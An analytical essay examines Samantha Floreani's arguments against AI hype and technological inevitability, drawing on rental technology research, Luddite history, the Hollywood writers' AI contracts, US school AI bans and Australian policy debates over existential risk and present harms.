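# Samantha Floreani's critique of AI hype and technological inevitability

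## Who Samantha Floreani is and what they have written about AI

Samantha Floreani is a digital-rights advocate and writer based in Melbourne, Australia. They argue that the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) is a political choice, and that a society may examine a technology and refuse it. In 2020 Floreani began working for Digital Rights Watch, an Australian charity that campaigns for human rights online, and later became its Head of Policy, a post they have since left. They host a radio programme about technology and are writing a doctorate at Monash University on the software that real estate agents and landlords use to choose and manage tenants.

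Floreani opposes the idea of technological inevitability, the claim that a technology will spread whatever people decide, so they can only adapt. A government that believes this of AI will focus on retraining workers and will seldom ask whether a particular use should go ahead. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology companies, also warns against accepting the industry's present course as inevitable, and says the warning holds "whether or not the technology even works well". This point also helps in understanding Floreani's critique, because evidence that an AI system works does not mean people have to accept it.

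AI hype means exaggerated claims about what AI can or will do, whether hopeful or fearful. It includes exaggerated claims about existential risk, which is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Anyone who calls a warning "hype" is claiming that the danger is smaller than the warning suggests, and needs evidence for that. Critics who apply the word to existential risk usually want more attention for harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and worse working conditions.

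Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content after training on large amounts of existing material, has dominated public discussion of AI since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Much of Floreani's work concerns other systems, such as those used for facial recognition, tenant scoring and automated welfare decisions, most of which are not generative. Readers who think of AI only as chatbots will find parts of the argument puzzling.

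### Privacy, surveillance and the rental market

Samantha Floreani came to AI through privacy work. Their profile at the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, lists roles as a senior policy analyst at the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner, the state's privacy regulator, and as a privacy and technology specialist at the consultancy Salinger Privacy. They also sat on the board of the Australian Privacy Foundation and, as program director of Code Like a Girl, developed ways for women and non-binary people to enter technology.

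In May 2020, while studying data science at postgraduate level, Floreani joined Digital Rights Watch as Campaigns Officer. Activists, academics and rights organisations had founded the charity four years earlier, largely in response to a law that made telecommunications companies keep records of their customers' communications. By 2022 Floreani was its program lead and was speaking about facial recognition in large Australian retailers. Looking back on that year, the charity also objected to facial recognition in pubs and clubs. Operators presented the technology as a measure against gambling harm, but the charity believed it served the gambling industry. In later writing, Floreani often reasons in the same way, starting from a company's stated purpose and then asking who gains convenience or money and who has to live under surveillance.

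Triple R's profile of Samantha Floreani lists them as a regular host of *Byte Into IT*, the Melbourne station's technology and digital culture programme, with episodes as recent as June 2026. Floreani had earlier appeared on the station as a guest. In *Rent-Tech* (October 2023), they discussed what rental platforms do with renters' data, how little the Privacy Act requires of those platforms, and what the apps cost.

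Floreani has developed the argument in most detail in their work on renting. On 4 October 2022, the Guardian published their column with a headline warning that a data breach at a real estate agent would be devastating for renters. Within a month, the paper reported that a breach at a Melbourne agency had exposed the details of renters and landlords. Digital Rights Watch (2023) lists both articles on a page about "RentTech", the platforms that now mediate almost every step between renters and landlords, from searching for a home to requesting a repair.

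That page gives the example of rental bids, which are offers above the advertised rent. Some Australian rules forbid agents to solicit them, but an application platform that lets applicants edit the "rental amount" field still brings in higher offers without an agent asking. Digital Rights Watch also points out that about two thirds of real estate agents fall outside the Privacy Act because of an exemption for small businesses. It concludes that what companies call disruption often makes existing problems worse. Yet most of its remedies leave the technology in place. The charity wants limits on the data landlords may collect, free ways to apply and pay, a real choice for renters about whether to use a platform, and an investigation of public alternatives to the private application systems. It calls for a ban only on designs that exist to evade the law.

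Floreani is also researching this subject for a doctorate. The thesis is called *The political economy of real estate technologies and housing injustice in Australia*, according to Floreani's profile at the ADM+S Centre, a publicly funded research centre on automated decision-making with a base at Monash. The supervisors are Mark Andrejevic, a media scholar, and Jathan Sadowski, who has written about digital platforms as a new kind of landlord and whom Floreani had already praised in print as a contemporary Luddite. Floreani also plans to look for uses of technology that might reduce housing injustice, which suggests that they don't oppose technology as such.

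The fieldwork is called *The Machine-Readable Renter*. In *Explanatory Statement*, Andrejevic and Floreani tell prospective participants that they will be interviewed for about an hour, talking about their experience and showing Floreani an app, website or platform they have used. People who refuse to use RentTech or cannot use it may also take part. That is a sensible choice for a researcher interested in refusal, since these people know the consequences of saying no. Volunteers with a view on rental apps are not a random sample of renters, so the interviews can show how the software affects people's lives but not how often it shuts someone out. A summary of the results is due in mid-2027. In ADM+S Centre's *How is rental tech changing the way we rent?* (2025), Floreani said the tools promise convenience, efficiency and profit to agents and landlords, and asked the question behind the study,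 which is what they mean for renters.

Some evidence on the wider market already exists, and Floreani helped to produce it. Maalsen, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Implications of tenant data collection in housing*, a report by eleven researchers including Floreani and Sadowski, examined how private and social landlords in Australia collect and use applicants' information. About a third of Australian households rent. In the private sector, an applicant's income and the completeness of the form can feed into a score that guides the choice of tenant, and applicants often cannot find out how the scoring works. In social housing, automated screening can help to determine who gets priority. Sophia Maalsen, who led the study, said in AHURI's *New laws needed to protect renters from data-hungry PropTech* (2026) that the industry already uses AI to rank applicants. (AHURI is the Australian Housing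 and Urban Research Institute, which published the report.)

Maalsen and colleagues also report benefits. Applications move faster, agents say the software companies help them comply with data rules, and in social housing the tools are useful for finding the tenants in greatest need. The policy options reflect these mixed findings and amount to fairly moderate regulation: extending the Privacy Act to small businesses, overseeing the algorithms, and perhaps limiting automated systems to filtering on objective criteria such as verified income. Because the paper has eleven authors, it shows what Floreani was willing to endorse but is a poor guide to how far Floreani would go alone.

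Somebody who studies renting could easily come to ask who controls a technology and who it harms. The agent or landlord picks the platform, while the renter supplies the data, bears the risk of a breach and is affected by the score. A renter who declines the form may lose the home, so complaints about the platform can't be dismissed by saying that nobody has to use it. If one person cannot refuse on their own, then refusal, where it is justified, has to come from a tenants' movement, a regulator or a parliament. Floreani's writing about AI extends this point from housing to technology in general.

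### Two essays on power and refusal

Floreani set out the privacy half of this reasoning in *The New Privacy Paradox*, an essay published in September 2022 in the Australian literary magazine Kill Your Darlings. They argue that privacy is a matter of power, because protecting it limits what companies and governments can do with the information they hold. Although everyone has a formal right to privacy, Floreani writes, the people with the least power have to give it up to get the most basic services.

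The essay describes renters who hand over bank statements and years of rental history, and answer questions about their punctuality at work and their pets, while most never learn the landlord's name. It also describes Workforce Australia, the federal employment-services scheme, which required welfare recipients to disclose illnesses, disabilities and caring duties to a decision-making system or risk losing their payments. Floreani asks what consent can mean when the alternative is not being able to afford food, and adds that nobody would demand such intimate details from the wealthy. They also recall Robodebt, the automated scheme through which an earlier Australian government unlawfully claimed debts from people on welfare.

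The "paradox" of the title is that privacy also protects people who do harm, as it long shielded abuse within the home. Floreani acknowledges this complication but still defends the right to privacy. They blame unequal power over information, which lets some people hoard it and forces others to give it away. This reply is reasonable, but it leaves open how an institution should decide whose privacy comes first in a given case. The essay contains little about AI by name, but it judges automated systems by asking who must submit to them, a method Floreani was already using before ChatGPT existed.

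The second essay, *Homesick for Another Internet* (July 2024), brings in generative AI. Floreani begins with the fashion for the early web's look, including its clumsy backgrounds and pixel art, and reads it as a longing for a time when the future of technology still seemed undecided. They do not entirely trust this nostalgia, because companies had been privatising the internet for almost a decade by 2000 and, as the writer Ben Tarnoff points out, early users tended to be whiter and richer.

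The essay then discusses how critics of technology come to look ridiculous. Its example is Frank Navasky, a newspaper columnist in the 1998 film *You've Got Mail* who distrusts computers and is played for laughs. Floreani argues that billionaires and investors benefit when people believe human progress depends on the technology industry, because critics of the industry then look like enemies of progress. Floreani cites the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who likened standing in the way of AI to murder. On this argument, belief in inevitability persists because people stop asking whether they want a technology when asking makes them look foolish.

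The essay's claim about AI itself is bolder and less secure. Floreani writes that popular AI techniques look for patterns in huge amounts of data and make predictions from them, and so "trap us in cycles". The mechanism is clear enough for decisions about people. A recruitment tool that learns from a firm's past hires will tend to favour applicants who resemble them, so if most of those hires were men, women lose out. Floreani then extends the point to culture, calling the output of generative AI average writing, "mathematically and stylistically", and arguing that tools like ChatGPT could never do the work of political imagination.

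Here the conclusion follows less well from the mechanism. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and picks among them, rather than averaging the texts it learned from, so it can produce a sentence that nobody has written before. Its prose may still be bland, and many readers have found it so, but this does not follow from the use of old data alone, and the essay offers no measurement of blandness. The word "never" is a forecast, made in 2024, about the capabilities of a technology that was changing quickly.

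Floreani's political conclusion does not depend on the forecast. They propose a "politics of refusal", the view that rejecting a technology is a legitimate collective decision, instead of the fantasy of leaving for a commune with no networked devices. People would consider a technology's consequences and who profits from it, and "decide when to say no". Someone could accept that a chatbot writes very well and still believe that a film studio or a welfare office should not use one.

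### Signed work and institutional positions

Floreani has published under their own name in Overland, Meanjin, the Guardian and Kill Your Darlings. This account relies on the two essays above, a 2023 Overland review of a history of the Luddites (Floreani (2023), in *Justice, death or revenge*), the published descriptions of the doctoral research, and Digital Rights Watch's policy papers. The text of Floreani's Guardian opinion columns, including one on AI and journalism, was not available.

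Digital Rights Watch's policy papers state the organisation's view, so they need to be treated separately from Floreani's own writing. They include *Safe and Responsible AI* (2023), submitted to the federal industry department, and *Submission to the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), written for a Senate inquiry. The web post *Submission* (2023) summarises the earlier paper under Floreani's name, but it sets out "our current position" and uses "we" throughout to mean the charity.

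This affects who gets credit for which argument. Floreani makes the case for refusing a technology in signed essays. The claim that both hopeful and fearful hype serve the companies selling AI comes from papers by the charity Digital Rights Watch. The nearest signed equivalent is the passage in Floreani's 2024 essay on what investors gain when critics look foolish. Floreani posted the charity's wording, and so very probably agrees with it.

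## The argument that AI is not inevitable

Floreani makes their fullest case against technological inevitability in a book review. On 20 November 2023, Overland published their review of *Blood in the Machine*, a history of the Luddites by the American technology journalist Brian Merchant. The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, and the word Luddism now also covers modern politics that draws on them. Floreani uses the history to argue that people today can turn down a technology, AI included. The argument runs roughly as follows:

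1. The Luddites objected to what employers did with machines. They had no quarrel with machinery as such, and many were skilled technicians.
2. People who profit from technology also profit from the story that the Luddites were fools who feared progress.
3. Calling somebody a Luddite is therefore no answer to their criticism.
4. People can judge a technology by its effects on those who live with it now, without waiting for the future its sellers promise.
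5. Workers have recently won limits on AI, so its spread is open to decision.
6. A society can therefore examine AI and say no.

The word "can" in the last line could mean that a society has the right to refuse a technology or that it is able to, and a society may have the right without the ability. Most of the argument supports the right, but believers in inevitability deny that society is able to refuse. On that point, Floreani relies mainly on workers' recent victories.

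### What the Luddites opposed

The history fits Nottinghamshire better than Yorkshire. *Engines of Mischief* (Randall, 2006) explains that Nottinghamshire's stocking knitters had long accepted "wide frames" for making other goods. They objected when hosiers, the merchants who controlled the trade, used these frames to make cheap stockings cut from flat cloth, which took less skill and threatened the knitters' rates. A crowd that broke into a hosier's house at Bulwell in November 1811 smashed the wide frames and spared the standard ones.

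Randall writes that in Yorkshire the conflict was "much more directly that of man versus machine". The croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand, faced shearing frames that would destroy their trade. A kinder use of the frames would probably not have satisfied them. Floreani's claim that the Luddites were not against technology is true of the croppers only in that they hated particular machines rather than all machines.

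Randall's account also bears on whether the Luddites were bound to lose. Nottingham hosiers agreed to better prices more than once in 1811, but nobody could enforce the agreements across the whole trade, and when it became clear that many hosiers would ignore them, the attacks resumed. In Yorkshire, small masters found that hand-finished cloth cost too much to compete, and reluctantly bought the machines. Competition did much to defeat the Luddites, but so did the government, which sent troops and made frame-breaking punishable by death. The knitters needed a rule that bound every hosier, and within days they gathered more than 10,000 signatures for a law to regulate their trade, but the House of Lords chose to reject the bill.

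### Booth and Mellor

Floreani gives a central place to a disagreement between two Yorkshire Luddites. John Booth suggested that machinery "might be man's chief blessing instead of his curse" if society were organised differently. George Mellor, whom the authorities later hanged, asked what use such sermons were to starving men.

The two men may never have said this. *A Real and Un-Automated Horse*, in the Cleveland Review of Books, notes that Merchant adapts oral histories and imagines some of Mellor's thoughts. Frank Peel, who wrote the first history of the movement in 1880, often printed recreated dialogue without a source, according to the online guide *The Centres of Yorkshire Luddism*. In his introduction to the 1968 reissue of Peel, the historian E. P. Thompson still thought Peel's general account of the Huddersfield area more accurate than later ones that treated Luddism as a purely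 industrial dispute. The exchange is safer to read as a statement of two positions than as a record of a conversation.

Booth claims that under other institutions, the same machine would help the people it now harms. Mellor does not deny this, but complains that a benefit that depends on a different society helps nobody in this one, and so gives workers no reason to put up with the machine now. Both men could be right. Floreani leans towards Mellor, and cites the historian David Noble, quoted by Merchant, who said that the craftsmen saw technology "in the present tense". Floreani also uses this point against people on the left who welcome automation now because they expect it to bring luxury for everyone once capitalism has gone.

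Judging a technology only by its present effects, however, leaves out people who would gain later. Peel, a keen free-trader, believed that the working class eventually grew more prosperous, and ended his second edition by saying so. If he was right, and if machines contributed, a Luddite victory might have made the croppers' grandchildren poorer. Mellor's answer is strongest when the harm is severe and the people who suffer it will never see the later gain. It is weaker against a tool that does modest harm now and may help doctors find a treatment in ten years. Floreani offers no rule for weighing present harm against later gain.

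### Uber, Amazon and the Hollywood writers

Floreani follows Merchant in treating Uber and Amazon's warehouses as modern counterparts of the early factories. They accuse both companies of underpaying workers, flouting regulation and undermining unions. They also note that Uber had long said drivers were not "core" to its business and was experimenting with autonomous vehicles, while Amazon had predicted fully automated warehouses by 2030. Floreani asks what evidence there is that technology controlled by such companies will bring workers leisure or dignity. That is a fair question for anyone who promises leisure. But two companies chosen for their bad record cannot show how automation usually turns out, and neither is an example of people successfully refusing a technology.

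Floreani uses the Hollywood writers' strike to argue that AI is not inevitable. Film and television writers in the Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that regulates the use of AI (Carpenter, *6 major takeaways from Hollywood writers' new WGA contract*). Floreani called the deal tentative, but Michigan Public (2023) had reported six weeks earlier that members had ratified it with 99% in favour.

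According to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*, the 2026 contract keeps every AI protection from 2023. It also requires companies to notify the Guild in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system that will produce output of its own. The Guild may then request a discussion, including about pay, but this provision does not let it refuse the license. Members approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456, and it runs until May 2030, according to the Guild's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement With AMPTP* (2026).

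This is good evidence for Floreani's argument. According to the Guild, the industry was shrinking and the health fund was short of money, so the writers might easily have traded away their limits on AI, but they kept them. However, they had a union that could stop production, which most people who work alongside AI lack. They also regulated the studios' use of AI rather than trying to keep it out of the industry altogether.

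### The alternatives

Near the end of the review, Floreani makes several proposals, each in about a sentence. Following Merchant, they want technology "integrated into our lives democratically and with care" instead of through reckless disruption. They suggest that Ben Tarnoff's history of the internet's privatisation could help people imagine publicly owned technology. Their example of an attempt to put society before profit is Project Cybersyn, in which Chile's socialist government of the early 1970s tried to manage state-run industry with a computer network. They also propose abolishing venture capital, private investment in young companies that might grow very fast, because they think it undermines democratic innovation.

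None of these alternatives comes with a mechanism for putting it into practice. Democratic control might mean an act of parliament, a union contract or a vote among tenants, and these could lead to different decisions about the same system. Public ownership does not guarantee that people are treated well, since Robodebt, which Floreani has criticised, was a government scheme. The 1973 coup ended Cybersyn before anyone could see how it would work in the long run. Without venture capital, Amazon could still pay for warehouse robots out of its revenue.

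A book review has little room for policy, but Floreani omits at least one practical idea from Merchant's book. The Cleveland reviewer notes that the cloth workers looked for ways to introduce machines on fairer terms, such as taxing the machines. Floreani asks what the world would be like if the Luddites had won, but leaves the answer to science fiction. The larger proposals all depend on the differently organised society that Booth had in mind. Floreani agrees with Mellor about the present and with Booth about the future. These views are consistent, but Floreani doesn't explain how society would get from one to the other.

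### Competition and the two kinds of inevitability

One can reply to Floreani without claiming that AI's future is fixed. In *The Best Resistance is a Demonstrated Alternative*, Brake distinguishes strong from weak inevitability. A strongly inevitable outcome is settled, with only its date open, while a weakly inevitable one is very likely as long as the dominant forces in the present system stay in place. Brake, who teaches engineering and uses AI tools daily, thinks that many predictions about AI are weak ones which people present as strong. He believes that nobody can "uninvent" generative AI, but that its consequences depend on how people respond.

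In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) come close to the strong version. They argue that inventions appear soon after their prerequisites do, often in several places at once. In 1886, for example, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same process for smelting aluminium. They say societies have restrained nuclear power because coal and gas can replace it, whereas nothing replaces nuclear weapons, and many countries built them. They admit that human cloning looks like a real exception, but reply that it would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They expect AI to give an advantage in nearly every kind of work, so that a country that declines it will fall behind.

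The three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends with a job advertisement. That is a reason to check their argument, as Drago does in *Technocalvinism*. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys yet built no carts, and that governments subsidised renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. His best objection is that the theory risks becoming impossible to test, because its defenders can say that any abandoned technology never offered a decisive advantage. The renewable energy example helps Floreani less than it seems to, because people reduced their dependence on coal by building a competitor to it, and a film writer or tenant who wants to refuse AI may have no competitor to offer.

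Weak inevitability is much harder to dismiss. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) summarises the political scientist Allan Dafoe's argument that economic and military competition limits what can happen on a large scale, even if everyone can make uncompetitive choices for a while. The small cloth masters of Yorkshire were free to refuse the machines for a while, but they bought them. The argument also applies to the AI researcher Virginia Dignum's remark on the Carnegie Council's podcast that AI is unlike the weather because its makers have "the option of not building it". Each maker has that option, but one who takes it may only lose the market to a competitor.

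Floreani is closer to weak inevitability than their conclusion suggests. They quote Merchant's line that automation is "the same story, time and time again", which is a claim about what the present system reliably produces. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) identifies a similar determinism in the writing of DAIR, a research institute critical of the AI industry. DAIR expects AI to entrench inequality unless people radically change its direction. Critics like these accept that existing institutions push technology in one direction, but they disagree with the industry about whether that is good and whether the institutions can change.

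The belief that AI is inevitable also helps drive its development. Fisher (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argues that the belief that AI will transform society creates pressure to get there first. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal on proposals to pause AI development: "I don't think it's going to happen." His forecast may have been sound, but he was one of a hundred senators with a vote, and if enough of them reason as he did, that alone will make the forecast come true. Floreani is right to attack the belief, although companies would still have to worry about rivals without it.

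### School bans and a billion users

In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of generative AI (Klein, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, 2026). New York's one-year moratorium covers about 600,000 children, roughly two thirds of the district, from the city's programme for two-year-olds to eighth grade, according to *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free*. Los Angeles barred all students from using generative AI on school-issued devices for the year (States Newsroom, *The largest US school districts restrict student AI use*, 2026). Until then, students there aged 13 or older who had completed some training could use approved tools, according to K-12 Dive.

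*America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that in March, New York's school district proposed guidelines that would have left most decisions about AI to individual teachers. Parents and teachers objected so strongly that the district withdrew the draft, and the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that it had "missed the mark". This is close to what Floreani means by a politics of refusal, because people organised against a technology whose adoption seemed settled and a public body changed course.

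The restrictions have large gaps. *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* allows staff to keep using AI to plan lessons, permits limited use in high schools and exempts assistive technology for disabled students. Enforcement is also difficult. Victor Lee, a Stanford education researcher, told Klein that generative AI is now "hard to disentangle" from other software because it appears in search results, design programs and translation tools. Los Angeles has told students not to interact with Google's AI summaries, though students will see them anyway. Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group, calls it "a lazy argument" to say that a ban is pointless because AI is everywhere. Her objection is reasonable, since a partly enforced rule can still stop a chatbot from writing a child's essay.

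The districts also acted before the evidence was settled. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) describes the research as mixed, with some studies finding that AI tutors improve learning and others linking AI-assisted essays to weaker critical thinking. Floreani wants people to assess a technology before deciding whether to use it. New York has paused first and expects recommendations in April 2027, which makes sense if a year without chatbots does a ten-year-old little harm. Waiting is also less risky for a school district than for a software company, because the district won't lose its pupils to a rival within months.

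Outside the classroom, usage figures support the reply. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published three weeks after Klein's article, reports 1.2 billion weekly users. The company had 900 million in late February, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. Some of these people use AI because an employer tells them to, but that can hardly explain most of the total. Unlike a renter faced with a landlord's platform, a person who dislikes ChatGPT can usually close it, and hundreds of millions come back every week. A government ban would take it away from people who like it.

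People can still refuse a particular use of an enormously popular product, as the writers and the school districts have done. A fourteen-year-old in Los Angeles can use ChatGPT at home, and count towards the 1.2 billion, while the school keeps it off classroom laptops. Refusing the product itself has been less successful. The New York and Los Angeles districts both blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23, but by May 2023 New York's chancellor was ready to "embrace" its potential, and by August Los Angeles was considering a more permissive policy.

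Stopping development is harder still, because rivals elsewhere must stop too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can either race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or agree to a mutual pause. In the model, a pause is easier to sustain when the winner would gain less, because even a smaller risk of losing control then makes racing not worth the risk. Moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence also helps, since neither side can be sure that racing would succeed. Confidence that the technology is coming therefore makes a race more likely, which lends some support to Floreani's argument against inevitability. But each advance in AI reduces that doubt, and union contracts and school rules don't restrain rival states.

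## Hype, existential risk and present harms

Digital Rights Watch has twice told Australian officials that nothing about AI is inevitable, in papers sent to the federal industry department on 26 July 2023 and to a Senate committee on 17 May 2024. Both times, the charity argued more for regulation than for refusal. It asked for laws against harms that AI was already causing and warned officials not to be distracted by talk of human extinction. Floreani is the contact for both papers, which give the organisation's view.

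Digital Rights Watch wrote in its *Submission to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2023) that much of the hype, both positive and negative, serves companies that would profit from "widespread adoption of their products in a low regulation environment". It urged the department not to be distracted by "longtermist hype, fearmongering and speculative fiction". (Longtermism is the view that people today should give great weight to the far future.) Ten months later, Digital Rights Watch gave the Senate committee the same passage almost word for word, and added that "AI" is usually a marketing term.

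### Harms and remedies

Most of the harms in the 2023 paper come from systems that classify people. Police had wrongly arrested at least three people after facial recognition misidentified them. Predictive policing had led to racial profiling, and a woman had received a lower limit on Apple's credit card than a man with a similar credit rating. Digital Rights Watch's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A ProPublica investigation found that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants higher risk about twice as often as white defendants. Digital Rights Watch cites the investigation but describes the finding slightly differently, saying the tool wrongly predicted that Black defendants were twice as likely to reoffend as white ones. The disparity ProPublica found is still a serious failure,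 and the charity also cites research in which COMPAS did no better than people with little or no experience of criminal justice.

The 2024 paper adds deepfakes, workplace monitoring and Robodebt. It also describes a case in which New York police got no useful match from a picture of a suspect. They thought he looked like Woody Harrelson, so they searched with a photograph of the actor instead and arrested someone who came up as a match. Digital Rights Watch quotes the researcher Lauren Kelly, who finds that automation often makes jobs more intense without eliminating them.

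The two papers propose similar remedies, although the second gives more attention to enforcement:

| Subject | July 2023 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | A federal Human Rights Act and a charter of digital rights | The same |
| Privacy | Reform of the Privacy Act; rights to opt out of automated decisions, appeal them and get an explanation | The same |
| AI law | A dedicated law modelled on the European Union's AI Act, with some uses banned | The EU's high-risk list as a starting point for bans and limits; no self-assessment by industry; no blanket exemption for national security |
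| Facial recognition | A ban on searching crowds or databases for a face; strict limits on checking one face against one record | A prohibition on the product of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company |
| Oversight | A joint parliamentary committee on digital affairs | A new regulator that can demand information, order retraining and stop some uses |
| Redress | No separate proposal | A right to redress and a ban on unfair treatment by AI |

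The case for a regulator is that, although discrimination is already illegal, people can hardly sue over a decision if they don't know that software influenced it. Digital Rights Watch takes an example from the writer Virginia Eubanks, in which an algorithm helps officials decide which children to remove from their families. The algorithm may discriminate across a whole population, yet no single family could prove it in court. A regulator with access to the system could look at all the decisions together. This argument doesn't depend on any view about extinction or on the charity's passage on hype.

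### Who benefits from fear of extinction

Critics of existential-risk talk often combine three claims: that it benefits AI companies, that it draws attention away from present harms, and that the danger is not real. The charity Digital Rights Watch makes the first claim outright and also warns of distraction. Fortune (2023) reported a similar concern from Meredith Whittaker, a former Google researcher, who suspected an attempt to divert attention from harms such as bias and disinformation. Digital Rights Watch only hints at the third claim. It writes of "so-called" existential risk and cites a magazine article whose title denies the risk, but offers no argument of its own. Floreani used the same "so-called" when summarising the paper in August 2023. An essay in Scientific American more bluntly accuses AI companies of using "pseudoscientific research reports" to direct regulators towards "imaginary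 scenarios".

Digital Rights Watch doesn't explain how fear helps a company that wants little regulation. Warning legislators that a product might kill everyone seems a poor way to avoid regulation. But the fear could advertise the product as immensely powerful, and rules aimed at future systems might not affect today's products. Floreani's summary also mentions regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. A large company might welcome expensive safety rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford. These benefits are all plausible, but the charity gives no example of a company that gained in any of these ways.

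Even proof that a company benefits from talk of a danger would not show that the danger is imaginary. A company that sells flood insurance benefits from talk of floods, but people can judge the risk by looking at the river. The same applies to hopeful claims. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a technology investor and former head of Google, predicted rapid progress by AI in mathematics, and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI hype, called the forecast "pure fantasy". According to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. Schmidt was right even though he had an interest in the prediction. A speaker's interest is a good reason to look for other evidence, but not a substitute for it.

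Who profits can also matter a great deal when the danger is real. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for slower AI development and proposed a plan to regulate the industry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he objected to letting the industry police itself. His objection is a better version of the charity's complaint because it doesn't depend on the warnings being false. The case against letting AI companies write the safety rules is stronger if AI could kill a great many people.

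In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture. He also writes that declining to build AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", which is the competitive argument for inevitability that Floreani opposes. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster and said the risks depend heavily on the choices of its builders and of the societies that govern it. Digital Rights Watch could agree with that view. Someone who fears extinction can still think the outcome is open, although Amodei seems to think companies have more choice about how they build AI than about whether they build it.

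### The replies in the same consultation

Good Ancestors Policy, another Australian advocacy group, told the industry department in 2023 that it worried the government was disregarding existential risk in pursuit of economic benefit. It asked the government to address existing harms such as misinformation and algorithmic bias, worse versions of them such as personalised scams, and new dangers such as AI systems that escape control. It also wanted a legal system that holds people accountable for harm their AI causes, and Digital Rights Watch asked the Senate for something similar a year later.

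GAP's chief executive, Greg Sadler, was also the spokesperson for a group of Australian experts who wrote to the industry minister, Ed Husic. According to Australians for AI Safety's *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI*, Husic had dismissed catastrophic risk as "darkly negative". The release comes from campaigners who wanted him to do more, but its account is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of extinction had taken over Australian policy. To show that this fear distracted from present harms, Digital Rights Watch would need to identify a measure against those harms that lost money or parliamentary time to work on extinction risk, and neither of its papers does so. The charity also complained that an earlier government paper had focused too heavily on economic gain, which may have been a bigger distraction in Australia than extinction risk.

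The Gradient Institute, a nonprofit that researches and audits AI systems, made the more detailed case. In *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, McCalman, Caetano and colleagues (2023) separate the risks of using AI for a particular purpose from the risks of developing it at all. A system that detects credit card fraud can wrongly block a customer's card, but it can't recommend a dangerous diet, so existing financial and consumer law can deal with it. But "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems, gain abilities that nobody designed or predicted as developers train them with more and more computing power. Tests may miss a dangerous ability that a user can discover after release. The institute therefore wanted rules on development, and said the government's discussion paper did not address these risks.

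McCalman and colleagues want developers to show that a frontier model poses no danger to the public before releasing it, as drug companies must with medicines. No developer could meet this standard if it were applied literally, because the institute itself argues that a test can miss a danger. Regulators accept some risk from medicines too. The institute does propose international standards to separate acceptable models from unacceptable ones, but it leaves the hard part, deciding which models are acceptable, to whoever writes the standards.

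The institute and the charity agreed more about the details of regulation than their language suggests. Both criticised the government's table of low, medium and high risk as too crude. Digital Rights Watch compared AI with cars, which have safety standards for the vehicle as well as speed limits for the driver, and wanted regulators to assess the risks of a technology separately from the risks of its use. Gradient drew nearly the same distinction. Both also worried about the power of the largest companies, and McCalman and colleagues warned that badly designed safety rules could entrench them. They disagreed mainly about the law. Digital Rights Watch wanted a general AI act like Europe's, while Gradient preferred to leave most uses of AI to existing regulators and write new law for frontier development.

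The work can also be split between agencies, with a privacy commissioner investigating a tenant-scoring company while a technical agency tests frontier models. In the later Senate inquiry, GAP proposed an AI Safety Institute to do such testing, and screening of synthetic DNA to make biological weapons harder to produce. Both proposals would cost money that could have gone to the privacy commissioner, but DNA screening is ordinary biosecurity regulation and has little in common with speculative fiction.

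### Capability and risk in 2026

In both papers, Digital Rights Watch placed these dangers in the "far-future". That judgement has become less plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that it now doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on newer tasks with checkable answers.

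A reanalysis supports the trend in METR's time horizons more than the exact figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could throw the horizons off by more than a factor of two in either direction. Ordinary work is also messier than a test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on research inside OpenAI and Google, this time requiring success in 80% of attempts. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

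Models are also weaker where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Critics can therefore still reasonably accuse a company of exaggeration, particularly if it presents a benchmark score as proof that its product can do somebody's job.

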